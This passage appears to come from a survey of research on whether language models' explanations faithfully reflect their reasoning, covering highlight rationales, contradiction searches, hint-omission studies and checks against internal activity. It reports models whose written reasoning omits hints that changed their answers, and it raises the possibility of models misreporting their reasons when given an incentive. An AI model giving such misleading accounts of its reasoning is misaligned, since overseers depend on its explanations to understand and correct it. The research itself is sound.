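Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that an explanation can be causally accurate and still mislead. They distinguish causal attribution, the chain of events that produced a behaviour, from social attribution, the intent that people read into it. When someone says "she drank the water because she was thirsty", the listener learns about her goal as well as the event. People also attribute goals to models, and an explanation influences which goals they attribute.

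Their main example is a system with two parts. A selector highlights some words in a text, and a predictor labels the text from those words alone. Researchers usually call the highlight faithful because the predictor received nothing else. But a review might call a film about the history of Iran interesting and its short length disappointing. If the selector associates "Iran" with negative reviews and has learned from human highlights to avoid choosing such words, it could select the label "negative" because of "Iran", then pass on only "disappointed". The highlight correctly identifies the predictor's input, but a reader would assume the system had given "disappointed" too much weight.

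A simulator that saw "disappointed" would correctly guess "negative". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore note that simulatability may not detect this failure, and Hase and colleagues agree that simulatability mainly captures causal attribution. A counterfactual test could detect the failure with the right edit, such as replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii". The system would switch to "positive", while a simulator relying on the highlight would still predict "negative".

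The selector can also pass on information in a form readers don't notice. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to guess such systems' decisions from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. For one system, the classifier was right about 69% of the time on film reviews, where chance was 50%. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used the positions.

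Their remedy is to make the highlight's role clear. The model first labels the whole text, and the selector then has to find words that lead the model to the same label on their own. Readers can take these words as evidence for a decision already made, but not necessarily as everything the model considered. Free-text rationales have the same ambiguity. A reader may take the sentence about sticks and hands as the steps that led to "contradiction", although a model in rationalising mode writes it after choosing the label.

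### Predicting a model from outside

An explainer can help others predict a model without access to the model's workings. Someone who knows the task can often predict most of a competent model's answers, and examples of its past decisions can reveal some of its habits. Someone who had studied only Model B's first four decisions could write the income rationale in good faith. The explainer in OPeX is a separate model, and in the tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations from other models provided most of the gain that a model's own explanations did.

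*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models' explanations of themselves are in a similar position, because the models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. It also cites evidence that models with comparable performance can explain their decisions in substantially different ways, although this evidence can't show whether their underlying mechanisms differed too.

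An explainer can still correctly identify what caused a model's decision without reading the model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues' system did this by editing prompts. It succeeded because it varied the suspected cause, which an explainer with only past decisions to work from can't do.

### Early tests of the link between label and rationale

Before large language models were common, researchers had begun looking for evidence beyond whether a rationale predicts the output. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested T5-Base models that write a label followed by a rationale. Because such a model could learn the two tasks separately, the researchers ran two experiments to look for signs of a connection between them.

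In one test, they added random noise to the numerical representations of the input words and increased the noise in steps. If the same process supports the label and the rationale, both should fail at about the same noise level. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a valid rationale at a noise variance of 15. At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its rationale was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the first version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. The pattern was similar on e-SNLI and the later version of CoS-E.

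In the other, they used gradients to find the words that most influenced the label, hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them, and retrained the model. This damaged the rationales more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that most influenced the rationale also damaged the labels more than hiding random words did, again on all three datasets.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Two unrelated functions of one network might fail at similarly high noise levels. A label and a rationale can also depend on the same word in different ways, as with the classifier that treats "empty-handed" as a cue for contradiction.

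Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions between one model's rationales. Their method had four steps:

1. Take a rationale the model has written, and turn it into a contradictory statement by removing "not" or switching to a template typical of another label.
2. Use a second network, trained to work backwards, to write a hypothesis that might lead the model to produce that statement.
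3. Give the model the original premise with the new hypothesis.
4. Check whether its new rationale exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that a guy is outside in the snow, the model predicted "entailment" with the rationale "Snowboarding is done outside." For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction" with the rationale "Snowboarding is not done outside."

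The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 1,044 pairs of contradictory rationales, 540 of them distinct. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.51% of the test set. Because this figure comes from one simple search, it isn't an estimate of how often the model contradicts itself. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand found none.

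A contradiction doesn't prove that either rationale is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that answers two questions about the same photograph, with one rationale mentioning a dog and the other stating that there is none. The model may have detected the dog only once, in which case both rationales are faithful and the error is in how it processed the image. Their snowboarding model predicted the label from the rationale alone, so the false statement about snowboarding probably did cause the wrong label. The contradiction was still a failure of simulatability, because a reader of the first rationale would have expected "entailment" the second time.

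### Hints that models did not mention

The best-known evidence from the era of large language models is a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They gave models prompts with added features that favoured a particular answer, then checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned those features. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the added text shifted the answers significantly, but the reasoning did not mention it. Hase and Potts add that the models interpreted other evidence in the prompt selectively, to reach a conclusion that seemed fixed in advance. The models in that study are now outdated, but many later ones behave similarly.

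Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Their hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time in every setting, and almost always for the squares and the metadata.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested the effect of a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, the sentence increased how often models chose that option by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B. The models then had to explain their choice. For three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and for the fourth, 6.4% did.

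Zaman and Srivastava dispute what such omissions show. They applied two other tests to reasoning that had failed to mention the hint:

- **Removing the reasoning.** They replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and checked whether the answer changed. It did in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares.
- **Unlearning a step.** They trained the model to forget one step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the cases they could test contained a step that mattered.

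They also found that a hint can influence the answer partly through reasoning that doesn't mention the hint. For example, reading that a professor favours option B may lead a model to write arguments for B, which then lead it to choose B. A reader who sees only the arguments would wrongly expect the model to choose B without the hint.

Their other argument is that repeated sampling often produces a mention of the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of questions. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a user normally sees one attempt, and even a 13% chance of a mention per attempt would produce at least one mention in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. For the metadata and squares hints, extra attempts made little difference.

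Mayne and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that stronger models follow such hints less often. If a hint doesn't change the answer, the model has nothing to disclose, so the test becomes less informative as models improve. The test can't show whether stronger models describe their ordinary reasons accurately. Hase and Potts showed that rewarding models during training for disclosing a hint's influence can also change the result.

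### Checks against internal measurements

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained explainers on the results of experiments inside a model. In one experiment, while the model completed "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what. In another, it had to predict the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question. The table shows the percentage of predictions that explainers of Qwen3-8B got entirely right.

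| Explainer | Replacing internal activity | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Training made by far the largest difference, and Qwen's explanations were better than Llama's. Only the first experiment changes the model's internal activity, because the effect of a hint can be seen from the outputs alone.

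A third task was to describe which kinds of text activate a particular internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. A language-model judge compared the descriptions with reference descriptions. The trained model scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and 40.1 for an untrained method. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, scored 77.0. The advantage on this task therefore seems to come from having internal activity similar to that of the model being explained, which a different model can also have.

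These results are evidence that models can learn to report something about their computation, but they don't show that ordinary rationales do so. As in *Introspective Coupling*, the questions pointed to the factor that a free-text rationale would have to identify, and on the two internal tasks the explainer also received the relevant activity as input. The explainer was a copy of the original model, trained to describe it while the original's parameters stayed fixed. Li and colleagues warn that such explanations must always be checked by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

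Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, tested free-text explanations against a model's internal activity. Each question requires two facts to answer. For example, finding the country of origin of the director of *Persona* requires the facts that Ingmar Bergman directed the film and that he came from Sweden. The model answers and then explains its answer, and another language model extracts the director's name from the explanation. The researchers then decode the first model's internal activity from when it read the question and check whether that name appears. If it does, they count the explanation as faithful.

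When the models answered correctly, the share of explanations that passed was 48.4% for the smallest Gemma 2 model, 60.8% for the middle-sized one, 68.8% for the largest, and 51.1% for Mistral-7B. The models answered only 7% to 22% of the questions correctly, so these percentages describe a minority of cases.

The explanations that failed resemble the income rationale for Model B. A model might have learned to associate *Persona* directly with Sweden, without identifying the director. An explanation that named Bergman would be true of the film and support the right answer, but describe a step the model never took. But the check can err in both directions, because the decoding may miss a name the model used, and a name can be present in the internal activity without influencing the answer.

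Eftekharizadeh's study shows how easily the last problem can mislead researchers. Eftekharizadeh tested whether models use information about the expert's hint when they write their explanations. In one model, a direction in the internal activity closely tracked the hint (R² = 0.95), and altering the activity along this direction while the model was explaining its answer changed its output. Most of this effect had nothing to do with which option the expert had chosen, because altering the activity along a direction fitted to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it. The effect therefore doesn't prove that the model was using the hint.

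None of the three kinds of internal evidence passed its control in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the alterations compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the question remains open, since a failed control shows only that the evidence was insufficient. Internal measurements also need interpretation, and different ones can disagree. In Zaman and Srivastava's work, Gemma's reasoning did relatively well on the test that removed it and relatively badly on the test that made the model unlearn its steps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* attributes such disagreements to the measures' different assumptions.

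### Is predictive value the faithfulness worth having?

The case for treating predictive value as faithfulness is strongest when the reader wants to know what a model will do. Someone who only needs to know which numbers a program will accept doesn't need to know whether it checks them by dividing or by adding their digits. Experiments on a model's internals also test predictions, such as what the model will output if researchers replace some of its activity. On this view, these experiments extend simulatability to a wider range of changes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* cites a similar position that treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness where the predictor is a person or a language model.

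Those who distinguish simulatability from faithfulness can point to readers who need to do more than predict the output. Poché and colleagues describe simulatability as shifting attention from internal faithfulness to usefulness, and usefulness depends on the reader's purpose. A North resident earning $22,000 who believed Model B's rationale might work to earn more, reapply and be rejected again. A developer who believed it would adjust the income threshold and leave the district rule in place. Both need to know the cause of the decision because they intend to change something that the original test held fixed.

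The loan example suggests that much of the disagreement is about which inputs the test covers. A high score is good evidence that a rationale captures the model's criteria if the test includes inputs where the stated reason and plausible alternatives would lead to different outputs. Without such inputs, a high score is weak evidence, however large the test is.

A broad test may still miss the inputs that matter most. Mayne and colleagues note that NSG measures average performance and may give too little assurance where the worst case matters. They also leave open whether explanations that are faithful in ordinary conditions stay faithful when a model has an incentive to misreport its reasons. Their seven datasets gave the models no clear incentive to do this, so good predictions on those datasets don't show whether the explanations would stay faithful.
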